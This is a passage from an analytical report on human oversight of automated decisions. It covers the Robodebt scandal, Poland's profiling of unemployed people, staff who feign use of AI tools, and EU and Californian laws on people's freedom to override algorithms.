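By 3 March, DHS had a draft budget proposal that didn't mention averaging. It stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same and that no legislation was required. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

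The Royal Commission noticed that officials' estimate of the scheme's savings had hardly changed, from A$1.2 billion in February to A$1.1 billion in the proposal, for the same number of reviews. The Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed that the scheme no longer used averaging or no longer needed legislation.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, deliberately told two DSS officials on 27 February that the revised scheme wouldn't use averaging, and deleted the reference to it. It also found that by 25 March those two officials knew the scheme still included averaging, but had accepted DHS's view that averaging was lawful. Serena Wilson, a more senior DSS official, still thought DHS had dropped it.

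The anti-corruption investigators also suspected that Withnell may have thought the scheme lawful. If so, he may have hidden its use of income averaging because he expected colleagues to object, not because he shared their doubts, so concealment is weak evidence of distrust.

Admitting the legal problem could have stopped the scheme. Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules for benefits people had received years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have been opposed. Withnell was also working to a rushed timetable. The investigators attributed his conduct partly to "unreasonable pressure" from Malisa Golightly, a DHS deputy secretary, and partly to his compliance staff's ignorance of social security law.

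The two inquiries disagree most about the most senior officials. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, knew the proposal was misleading but kept silent because Morrison wanted the scheme and averaging was essential to its savings. Campbell accepted that the proposal could mislead but said she hadn't noticed. She was concentrating on costings, her department was involved in 58 budget measures, and DSS was responsible for the law. The anti-corruption investigators found this believable, partly because the head of DSS, Finn Pratt, had also missed the problem and nobody had suggested he meant to deceive the Cabinet.

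The Royal Commission thought Morrison should have asked why DSS had apparently reversed its position. He replied that departments often settled their differences while developing a proposal, and that ministers relied on the final version. The investigators agreed with him and added that if he had asked, DSS would probably have told him that it now understood the scheme better.

### An explanation for the Ombudsman

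In September 2016, DHS went from testing the online scheme on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017, the press was reporting that many people had been billed for money they didn't owe. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government departments, began to examine the scheme.

Rather than disclose its 2014 advice, DSS got one of its own lawyers to write new advice supporting averaging. The lawyer cited no statute or court decision. The Royal Commission found that the advice was wrong and that the lawyer had been under pressure, and said DSS had "obtained cover".

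DSS at first gave the Ombudsman only the new advice. When the Ombudsman asked for any earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 advice. They said that DHS had since changed the scheme to let recipients correct the figures, and that this had settled DSS's concerns. But recipients could already do that under the original plan.

The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected law and policy. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, including to a Senate committee that had criticised the scheme.

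The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to. She had accepted the scheme in 2015 because DHS assured her it wouldn't use averaging, but later learned that it did. Telling the Ombudsman this would have meant admitting that she hadn't made sure DHS kept its word. It seems natural to infer that she wanted to avoid that admission. She too had eventually been persuaded that the scheme needed no legislation, so she may have misled the Ombudsman about a scheme she thought was legal.

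Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at DHS, did not warn executives that the 2017 advice was weak. The Royal Commission found that she stayed silent because she knew they didn't want to be warned. A later investigation concluded that her conduct wasn't corrupt.

### Legal advice left in draft

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In several cases, tribunal members set debts aside because income averaging alone couldn't prove them. DHS corrected those cases but kept using averaging in others. In most cases it didn't ask DSS to consider an appeal, which might have settled the law. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so few outsiders knew about them.

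In mid-2018, DHS did refer one such decision to DSS, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz whether averaging was lawful. In August, the firm advised in draft that it was not. The Royal Commission thought DSS should at least have asked the Solicitor-General immediately. DSS left the advice in draft, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

An official who doesn't want to act on legal advice can benefit from leaving it in draft, because they can say the question is still open until the lawyers finish. This is an inference, not a finding about anyone's motive, but the Royal Commission did recommend that both departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

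### Staff who objected

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch of the Department of Human Services (DHS), had reservations in 2014 about putting the idea for the scheme forward without testing. Mark Gladman, a senior DHS lawyer, said he raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in July 2017 after nobody acted on her warnings.

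In January 2017, a long-serving DHS worker told a journalist that staff had warned of incorrect debts. According to a summary of the complaint, officers weren't allowed to check automated results against evidence that recipients had already supplied. In under 15 minutes, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated comments for the journalist that didn't address the incorrect debts. A media statement dismissed the claims, although DHS had recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check. The Royal Commission found that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices.

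Throughout 2016, officials also left staff's concerns out of their briefings to the minister, which reported record numbers of reviews and large savings. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. DHS may have reviewed individual cases afterward, but the deaths didn't prompt it to review the scheme.

In most of these accounts, superiors ignored people. Macdonald also mentions unnamed public servants who felt silenced, some of whom left. But workers who expect to be ignored may stop objecting even if they fear no one.

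### Savings, ministers, careers and belief

The Royal Commission's strongest evidence concerns savings. It found that managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and didn't ask whether they should be doing it at all. The government had announced the savings in its budget, whereas naviHealth's cost target applied to coordinators' own patients. Abandoning income averaging would therefore have meant explaining a budget shortfall.

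The Royal Commission also found that public servants deferred to ministers, and was struck by how far they would go to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The officials answered to politicians who faced re-election, whereas some bail judges face re-election themselves. Morrison had promised in January 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

Golightly told Wilson that Morrison, the minister, wanted to proceed without legislation. Morrison denied it, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that he had ever said so. Some officials may therefore have been deferring to a preference he had never expressed.

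Fear for one's career is harder to establish, because claims that a particular official kept quiet to protect a job are mostly inference. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (2024), the political scientist Richard Mulgan blames domineering leaders, a culture that didn't welcome bad news, and "fear of upsetting one's political masters". He also notes that reforms since the 1980s have put the heads of government agencies on limited-term contracts.

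The anti-corruption investigators thought it very unlikely that Campbell, who had already reached the top, would commit a serious crime to win favour with a junior Cabinet minister from another department. That is a good argument against ambition as her motive, but a weaker one against fear of losing her position, which people at the top may feel as much as anyone.

Diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes somebody else has checked, is also an inference, but it fits the 2015 decision well. Campbell left the legal questions to DSS. Wilson relied on DHS's assurance about averaging. Morrison relied on the heads of both departments, and the Cabinet committee worked mainly from Department of Finance summaries. None of them had independent legal advice, which the investigators thought would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead without new legislation. According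 to the Goulburn Post, the Royal Commission found that Christian Porter, a later social services minister, should at least have asked to see his department's legal advice.

Some officials sincerely believed the scheme was lawful. Both inquiries accepted this of Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, who had worked on the idea at DHS from the start. They reasoned that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, so automating it changed nothing in principle. Campbell told the Royal Commission, "At that time I thought it was legal" (The New Daily, 2023).

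A later sample of DHS records gives this belief some support. Of 1,117 income calculations, 714 relied on apportionment, a method similar to averaging, and in 457 of those the file held enough evidence for a proper calculation. But the sample covers 2003 to 2020, which includes the Robodebt years, so it is an imperfect guide to earlier practice.

A sincere belief that the scheme was legal doesn't explain why managers accepted so many doubtful results. An official could think averaging was lawful as a last resort and still know that it gave wrong answers for people with irregular work. The pilot had shown that about 60% of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts.

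### Later findings and refunds

The public service commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, published the results of conduct inquiries into 16 people in September 2024 (de Brouwer (2024), in *Section 72A Disclosure Notice*). Twelve had breached the public service's code of conduct. SBS reports that only Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, were named.

According to The New Daily (2024), Campbell's 12 breaches included failing to seek legal advice and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny. De Brouwer also found that she caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts could be inaccurate. That wording leaves open whether she distrusted them. De Brouwer found 13 breaches against Leon, although she had questioned the scheme's lawfulness in 2018.

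In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared Campbell, Morrison, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, another DSS official. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators can't be used in a criminal court.

The anti-corruption body cleared the four of corruption but agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration" in the scheme. Its inquiry was narrower than the Commission's and concerned honesty. It also accepted sworn denials that some people gave a decade after the events. The documents from 2015 are better evidence of what officials had been told, but they can't show whether a busy department head noticed a missing word.

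In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action by recipients that November.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Polish job centres used another automated system from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch. It placed each unemployed person in one of three categories, which affected the help they could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how front-line staff asked the questions in a computer-based interview. An unemployed person in Poland therefore dealt with an official before the system produced its result, unlike most people with a Robodebt debt.

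That official's judgement mattered because the unemployed person had little recourse. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people had no right to learn how the system had assessed them, challenge its decision or demand that a human intervene. A clerk who thought the category was wrong might have been the only person who could object. A clerk who expected the wrong category could also have steered the answers during the interview, as some Allegheny workers did with the information they entered.

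## Managers who pretend to use AI

Besides following or overriding a recommendation, a manager can pretend to use the system while making the decision another way, which is called symbolic compliance. A hotel manager might approve the software's roster of five housekeepers and then phone an agency for two more. Similarly, a Polish clerk who steered an interview towards a chosen category would have left a record of agreeing with the computer. In most records, symbolic compliance looks the same as following the recommendation.

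Suppose the software recommends five housekeepers and the manager thinks the hotel needs seven:

| What the manager does | What the software records | Does the recommendation change the staffing? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves five and brings in five | Followed | Yes |
| Rejects five and brings in seven | Overridden | No |
| Approves five, then hires two more through an agency | Followed | No |
| Enters extra late check-outs until the software recommends seven | Followed | No |

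The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the procedures help with the work. If a procedure would interfere with the work, the organisation can keep it on paper and let staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and it works best when nobody inspects the work too closely.

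*Human Resource Analytics and HR Practice*, a doctoral thesis, describes how personnel departments have formally accepted data analysis as a proper basis for decisions about staff, but there is still a persistent gap between adopting it and using it in everyday work.

Meyer and Rowan wrote mainly about organisations that give outsiders a false picture of how they work. A manager who gives superiors a false picture takes a bigger risk, because they may believe it and act on it.

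### Account managers and a sales model

*Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes a sales department where managers pretended to use AI. The researchers spent two years at a large telecoms company whose 100 account managers sold to other businesses, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020). The account managers took customers to lunch and sporting events, and kept track of their family lives. The company's data scientists then introduced algorithms that predicted what customers needed from large sets of historical data, so account managers would know where to look for sales.

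The data scientists were unfamiliar with selling, and the two groups disagreed about what was worth knowing. Pachidi and Huysman (2024) report in *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists* that the groups' views were too far apart for them to combine their methods. Pachidi and Huysman (2018) use a telecoms sales department as their example in an earlier chapter, *Organizational intelligence in the digital age*, and point out that such algorithms often miss the personal relationship between account manager and customer. For instance, a model might recommend offering a customer a bigger contract because similar firms had bought one, when the account manager had heard over lunch that the customer was about to close an office.

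*Make Way for the Algorithms* describes account managers who said they were using a model to find sales opportunities but used it very little. The data scientists concealed this and told management that the new approach was a great success. The paper calls the account managers' behaviour "symbolic conformity" and the data scientists' "symbolic advocacy". The account managers' apparent cooperation made the success story believable, and that story gave them no reason to stop pretending. Management introduced the model fully, and the account managers became redundant.

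It is easy to see how management could have been misled. If an account manager claims to use the model and wins €1 million of orders through old contacts, a report can truthfully list €1 million of sales by a user of the model. (The published accounts don't say which figures the data scientists used.)

### Why pretending looked safe

Pachidi told Cambridge Judge Business School that people often play along with a new system because they have no time to question it or don't want to seem like bad colleagues. This is a general explanation, so it may not cover everything these account managers feared.

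The attraction is clearer with some invented numbers. Suppose that acting on a recommendation the account manager distrusts would cost 5 units in lost bonus, and rejecting it openly would cost 3 units in arguments. Pretending takes 1 unit of effort, and being found out would cost another 6. If q is the chance of being found out, pretending is the cheapest choice when

1 + 6q < 3

or when q is below one in three. At this company the chance must have seemed low, because the data scientists were the people best placed to notice and they had a reason to keep quiet.

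The calculation leaves out the longer-term harm of pretending, which helped entrench the model. But each account manager had little influence over that. One who admitted to ignoring the model would have had to argue with management alone, while 99 others went on reporting that they used it.

Objecting might not have saved anyone's job. Management may have wanted a smaller sales force anyway, and one company's case can't show what would have happened otherwise. The outcome also doesn't prove that the account managers were right about the model. *Make Way for the Algorithms* describes a company that made a radical change without good evidence that the new method sold more, but the lack of such evidence doesn't mean the method sold less.

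The account managers thought the change was undesirable, but the published accounts don't separate their doubts about the predictions from fear for their role. Either motive would have led to much the same behavior.

### Leads worth one euro

Pretending was not new in this sales department. *Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016) describes how account managers at what appears to be the same company dealt with its customer database. Pachidi's doctoral thesis, *Crunching the numbers* (2016), presents both subjects as parts of a single field study. The paper draws on 77 recorded interviews and 85 hours of observation. The database stored information about customers and possible sales but did not recommend decisions, so this is evidence about how people satisfy a measure, not about how they treat advice.

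The company wanted a sales lead for every type of product with every customer. A report listed the gaps, known as white spots, and account managers had to explain theirs to a superior. Sometimes the customer didn't want the product. Some account managers then entered a lead worth one euro, which one of them said got you "off the hook", because recording "no opportunity" meant making sure that there really was none.

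Account managers also hid real opportunities. A big lead attracted questions from managers, unwanted help from colleagues who wanted a bonus, and sometimes a higher sales target for the following year. So an account manager might record a €1 million lead as €100,000 and correct it later, since changes to early entries left no trace.

The database added 40% of each lead's value to the sales forecast. A €1 million lead would add €400,000 if entered honestly, but only €40,000 if entered at €100,000. The one-euro lead added 40 cents and still removed a white spot, as a real lead would.

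Meanwhile the account managers kept their own records in spreadsheets and notebooks, and some of their immediate superiors knew. A manager who worked with the sales data said that salespeople and their sales managers discussed the real figures but put other figures in the database to keep headquarters from bothering them. One account manager, however, said he would always enter the full million, and called his colleagues' game of hide and seek ridiculous.

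False entries like these can make distrust of a model self-fulfilling. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the data scientists' algorithms learned from the recorded leads. If they did, the account managers would have been right to doubt the predictions, but also partly responsible for the errors.

### Managers who credit AI with their own work

Enriquez (2026), in *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, describes managers who write an error-free draft themselves and say that AI wrote it, although the AI tool had failed to produce a coherent version.

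Enriquez, a sociologist, interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months, starting in spring 2025. The managers said they complained less and tried to look skilled with AI because executives expected optimism about it and jobs were hard to find. Some were under pressure to show that they used AI every day, even when it didn't help them or their teams. Some felt they had to post on LinkedIn about their "exciting" uses of it.

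These managers distrusted the tool, at least in the case of the drafts, because they had tried it. The risk of saying so was also fairly clear, since a manager who said the tool had failed might look out of date in a weak job market. It is less clear that the tools were at fault, because a manager with little practice may get poor results from a tool that works well for someone else.

The interviews are also weak evidence of how common this is. Enriquez's article doesn't say how she found the 50 managers, where they worked, or how many of them had passed off their own work as AI output. The interviews followed earlier research on the troubles of gig workers, and managers with similar troubles may have been more willing to talk. Some may also have played down how much AI had helped them, like the Upwork workers who hid their AI use from an evaluator. Nobody appears to have compared the managers'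 accounts with their employers' usage logs.

Enriquez also cites a survey, reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which senior executives rated generative AI as far more useful than white-collar workers did. Feigned success would help produce such a gap, but so would differences between executives' work and their staff's.

### What the employer tracks

People can pretend to use AI only if their employer tracks something other than the decision itself. In one of Enriquez's earlier examples, an Amazon driver in 2019 received a delivery route with no way in and no way out. The driver could leave the route, deliver the parcel and get an automatic citation, or obey the software and never deliver it. Because the software recorded where the van went, the driver couldn't leave the route and pretend to have followed it.

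Office work usually leaves less of a record. An employer can see that a manager opened an AI tool on Monday morning, but not whether the manager used its output. Managers can therefore easily satisfy a rule that everyone must use AI daily by typing in a question and ignoring the answer.

Deloitte, the consultancy, notes that organisations are reaching limits on their use of tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers measure and charge for AI use. A team that runs pointless queries to look busy could use up part of an allowance that someone else needed. Deloitte also argues that adoption figures miss the behaviour that matters most, such as judgement and experimentation. Its evidence is an informal poll of 1,700 people at a webinar, and it sells advice on the subject, but the argument doesn't depend much on the poll.

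### Managers who expect to lose authority

In the cases so far, staff doubted the technology. Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School argue that managers may also adopt a technology only for show even when they believe it works. Their February 2026 working paper describes what they call self-disruptive technologies, which improve an organisation's performance but weaken the role of the person who has to approve them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma* presents the paper as a theoretical framework and mentions no survey, experiment or other data.

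Narayandas and Zhang describe three ways a role can shrink, and a recruiter could experience all of them. If AI draws up the shortlist and carries out the first assessments, the recruiter spends less time judging people and more time monitoring software (role compression). If the AI also decides which candidate ranks first, authority has moved away from the recruiter (a control shift). If the recruiter becomes involved only when the software flags a problem, their influence over the whole process has narrowed (span erosion). The recruiter's job title and salary can stay the same throughout.

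A procurement manager might delay an AI tool that clearly cuts costs because it would centralise decisions that give the manager influence. Or the manager might approve the tool, praise it in meetings and change nothing. Narayandas described this attitude as "I will smile, but I will not adopt" in an interview for HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*.

In the same interview, Narayandas said that people whose identity is under threat don't react rationally or make an economic decision. That seems too strong. The telecoms company's account managers lost their jobs, so their worry about the model was reasonable, even if pretending to use it was a poor response. A manager who expects a tool to remove the part of the job that justifies their salary has an economic reason to resist.

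The Harvard framework and the telecoms study also differ on what pretending achieves. Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary describes symbolic adoption as a way for a team to keep things as they are, but the telecoms account managers' pretence helped bring about the change they opposed. I think both can happen, depending on whether anyone gains by reporting success. A tool that nobody promotes may fall out of use after everyone has politely agreed to use it. At the telecoms company, data scientists gained because their standing rose with the model's.

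Narayandas and Zhang propose a package of measures to make it easier for managers to accept AI, which includes redefining the job around harder judgements, giving managers the right to override, presenting AI as a help rather than a replacement, making credible promises of other work, and getting senior executives to back the change. They argue that the measures work only together. A manager who can override an AI system keeps some control, but may feel no more useful if the system still does all the interesting work. This fits Lin and colleagues' appraisal experiment, in which letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. But nobody has published a trial of the whole package, and managers have good reason to believe a promise of other work only if the company has kept such promises before.

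### Pressure on the executives

Enriquez's managers felt pressure from executives, but the article doesn't cover who was pressing the executives. Narayandas told HCAMag that many chief executives announce ambitious AI plans and job cuts together. Employees then freeze and hope that someone else will go first. They have good reason to look enthusiastic and very little to report that a tool doesn't work.

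Pressure from investors may explain some of these announcements. A chief executive who has promised shareholders savings from AI would find it awkward to learn that managers are secretly doing the work themselves, much as abandoning Robodebt's averaging would have left a published budget short of money. This is an inference. As with owners' influence on rents, neither Enriquez's article nor the published accounts of Narayandas and Zhang's work includes a board paper or testimony that traces investor pressure to a manager's decision.

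At the telecoms company, investors' demands did reach account managers, though the demands were for sales forecasts, not AI savings. One account manager explained that the company was publicly traded and shareholders wanted to know what was coming. The sales director therefore wanted figures for the next few quarters and years, and account managers had to enter their opportunities. Another said they sometimes heard they should make the figures "a little bit more pretty" for head office. Pachidi and colleagues spoke to the company's directors only twice, but suspected that higher management tolerated some of this.

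If executives want good news and staff supply it, a programme can appear more successful than it is without anyone lying very much. A manager might overstate the results a little, a director might leave out the doubtful cases, and the chief executive might then sincerely call the programme a success.

### When recorded use rises and reliance doesn't

An employer that tracks AI use can easily mistake pretended use for real adoption. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 managers use an AI tool each week, and 25 of them regularly act on its advice. The company then makes weekly use compulsory and begins tracking it. The number of weekly users rises to 90, but the same 25 managers act on the advice, so recorded use has more than doubled while reliance hasn't changed. Trust may even have fallen if the new users find the tool disappointing.

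Adherence rates can mislead in the same way. If managers used to override 20 of every 100 recommendations, and now approve all 100 but correct the same 20 by phone afterwards, the adherence rate rises from 80% to 100% but the work doesn't change. The company also loses its record of where the managers disagreed, which it could have used to improve the software.

Pachidi and colleagues thought that recording every change to a sales opportunity would probably have discouraged account managers from disguising its value. But it might also have led them to keep more of the real information in their notebooks.

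A company can check more reliably by testing whether the recommendation changes what managers do. The telecoms company could have shown its account managers a random half of the customers its model picked out as promising. If the managers were no more likely to call those customers than the others, they were not relying on the model, whatever they told the data scientists. Comparing sales to the two groups would also have tested whether the model's advice was worth following. Both tests work only if the company uses records of calls and orders that staff can't easily fake.

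### Learning from a tool they had to use

A defender of mandates can reply that people can't judge a tool they have never tried, and that many would never try it without a mandate. Some who start out pretending may find the tool useful and then come to trust it. Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that trust could follow use in this way.

The telecoms company's customer database partly supports this reply. Account managers had to use it, and many of them gamed it, but they also relied on it to prepare for calls, plan their weeks and take over customers from colleagues. One called it "very important" because it gave an overview of all his opportunities. The same person could value the database and still enter a false lead when a report required one. The interviews don't show whether these account managers doubted the database at first, so they are better evidence that compulsory use and real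 use can coexist than that compulsory use leads to real use.

Forcing staff to follow analytics can also reduce what they learn. Pachidi and Huysman warned in their 2018 chapter that staff who must act solely on analytics may stop learning from direct experience and be unable to use what they already know. Fewer people would then be able to notice when the data were wrong.

Whether managers learn from a mandate to use AI probably depends on what it requires. Asking them to try a tool on ten real tasks and report what went wrong gives them more reason to pay attention to it than counting their logins, which only encourages them to log in. HCAMag cites a report by the technology company Kyndryl that found that organisations that prepare their workforce are pulling ahead on AI, while adoption stalls where employees have to work it out for themselves. This is a correlation, and well-run companies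 may simply be better at both preparing staff and adopting AI.

Managers who do learn something from using AI may keep it to themselves if jobs are at risk. An account manager who tried the sales model and found that it worked would have had good reason to tell nobody, because its success would have strengthened the case for having fewer account managers.

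## Human-oversight rules and the freedom to disagree

Many laws on automated decisions rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. That person usually works for the organisation that chose the software, and may have the same reasons as a naviHealth coordinator or a telecoms account manager to keep quiet about a bad recommendation. Lawmakers can easily give this person the power to override the software, but few of these laws attempt the harder task of making sure the person can use that power without losing a bonus or a job.

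### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many that sort job applicants, evaluate workers or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The hypothetical hotel's roster software probably wouldn't qualify, because it estimates how many housekeepers the hotel needs and doesn't evaluate individual workers.

Article 14 is mostly about design, so its duties fall mainly on the supplier. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out five things that the supplier must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

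| Paragraph | What overseers must be able to do | Does it help someone who already distrusts a recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice malfunctions | It may give them better grounds for objecting |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Hardly, since they aren't accepting the output by accident |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | It may, for the same reason as 4(a) |
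| 4(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Only if they can afford to use the power |
| 4(e) | Stop the system safely | Only if they can afford to use the power |

Allegheny County's call screeners and supervisors already had the power in 4(d), and some still agreed with the tool against their own judgement.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Either person can block the action by declining to confirm the match, so anyone who wants to follow the system needs a colleague's agreement, whereas in Allegheny people needed it to depart from the high-risk default.

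A second person adds less protection if both people answer to the same boss. If each has a 60% chance of rejecting a false match, and they judge independently, at least one will reject it 84% of the time. If they both stay silent in the same cases because they fear their boss, the figure stays at 60%.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A lawyer could reasonably argue that someone whose manager punishes overrides lacks both authority and support, but neither article mentions pay, discipline or dismissal. EU whistleblowing rules protect people who report breaches of the Act, but rejecting a recommendation is different from reporting a breach.

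None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, they take effect on 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include both articles.

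### Protection for people who oversee gig work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and taxi firms, goes further than Article 26. Both require overseers to have competence, training and authority, but the directive specifies that this includes the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing their job.

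EU legislators therefore know how to protect an overseer when they want to. This makes it harder to argue that the word "authority" in the AI Act already includes such protection.

A company can try to avoid the Directive's protection by claiming that it dismissed an overseer for another reason. The Directive makes companies prove their reasons once a worker has shown facts that suggest retaliation, but that rule covers people who perform platform work, such as couriers, and apparently not the office staff who check the software. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and they can add stronger protection.

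### When a score counts as the decision

EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice limited that option in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

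A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information. It argued that lenders made the decisions and SCHUFA merely informed them. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The Court reasoned that applicants would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't be required to.

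A hypothetical bank can illustrate how this relates to the cost of disagreement. The bank earns €500 on a loan that is repaid and loses €4,000 on one that isn't, so it should lend when the risk of default is below 500 / 4,500, or about 11%. One applicant's score implies a risk of 15%. The loan officer has seen the applicant's new permanent job contract, which the score omits, and puts the risk at 8%. If the officer is right, the bank would earn an average of 0.92 × €500 − 0.08 × €4,000 = €140 on the loan.

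The officer's bonus rises by €5 for a repaid loan and falls by €40 for a default, which matches the bank's interests. But the bank deducts another €100 if a loan defaults after an officer overrode the score. Approving the loan would therefore change the officer's expected bonus by 0.92 × €5 − 0.08 × €140 = −€6.60, so the officer refuses the loan.

If the officer's colleagues reason the same way, they might approve only 4 of every 200 applicants with low scores. The Court set no percentage, but a bank with that record would struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. The €100 deduction would have helped make the score count legally as a decision.

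The ruling applies whether the officers refused the other 196 applicants out of fear or because they agreed with the score, so nobody has to establish what the officers believed. However, it does nothing to protect the officers. An applicant may gain the right to have a person review the case, but another officer with €100 at stake is unlikely to change the answer.

### A named professional

California's SB 1120, enacted in September 2024 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not rely solely on data about a group of patients.

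When an insurer denies, delays or changes care, any written notice to the patient's doctor must include the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. If the patient is already receiving the care, the insurer can't stop it until the treating provider has agreed to a care plan.

A reviewer who must put their name on a refusal can't easily blame the software. Approvals don't require a name, so the rule gives the reviewer a personal reason to hesitate before refusing care, which may partly offset an insurer's pressure to save money. This effect is an inference from the rule's wording, and a reviewer who signs dozens of refusals a day may stop noticing their name on them.

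SB 1120 doesn't protect the reviewer from the insurer or restrict the targets an insurer sets for its staff. UnitedHealth already says that doctors make its coverage decisions, and the best evidence of pressure there concerns the coordinators who prepare cases for those doctors. The law might not apply to UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage patients anyway, since federal law overrides many state rules on those plans.

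### Bills to protect overrides

In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill that would have protected health workers who disagree with AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, the day he signed several other limits on AI at work. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for, but both vetoed bills would have protected health workers.

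AB 2575 would have banned retaliation against workers for relying on a clinical AI system, or for declining to rely on it, when they used their professional judgement. Suppose an AI system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, a nurse doesn't override it, and the patient dies. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would also have barred the hospital or the software company from arguing that the nurse's failure to step in was the real cause of the death. Without such protections, staff who are allowed to override an AI system can face retaliation for doing so or blame for not doing so.

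The California Hospital Association objected in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that hospitals would risk liability if they used peer review or discipline to address a clinician's mistaken override. The objection is serious because some overrides harm patients. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Newsom thought it was impractical for the bill to test whether an employer had acted "solely based on" the worker's decision. He also thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

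A narrower rule might meet part of the hospitals' objection. It could let employers discipline clinicians for careless decisions, as long as they punished a careless override no more harshly than an equally careless decision to follow the AI system. In the bank example, this would remove the extra €100 but keep the €40 that makes the officer careful. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to judge which decisions were equally careless.

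Newsom did sign AB 1979, which from January 2027 requires health facilities and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement when AI informs care. Breaches count as unprofessional conduct. California has strengthened the duty to exercise judgement without adding AB 2575's protection for staff who exercise it. Other employment laws may protect some of them.

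A similar federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), covers insurers' reviewers as well as hospital staff. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* forbids employers to punish a health professional for an appropriate override, including by dismissal, a worse schedule or a poor performance review. An employer could still say that the punishment was for missing a target, not for overriding. The bill's data rules might cover that case better. They prohibit employers from sharing data on how closely an identifiable professional follows an AI system's output, except with patients and in legal proceedings. A coordinator's deviation from nH Predict's dates seems to be this kind of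 data, so a target like naviHealth's would be difficult to enforce, at least if "sharing" includes passing the figures to a supervisor.

### What nurses have negotiated

Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) reports that 40% of respondents to a survey by the union National Nurses United said they couldn't override algorithmic predictions about patients' outcomes. The union was campaigning on the issue, and its members may not be typical of nurses. The article also cites a report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center needed a doctor's approval to question a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

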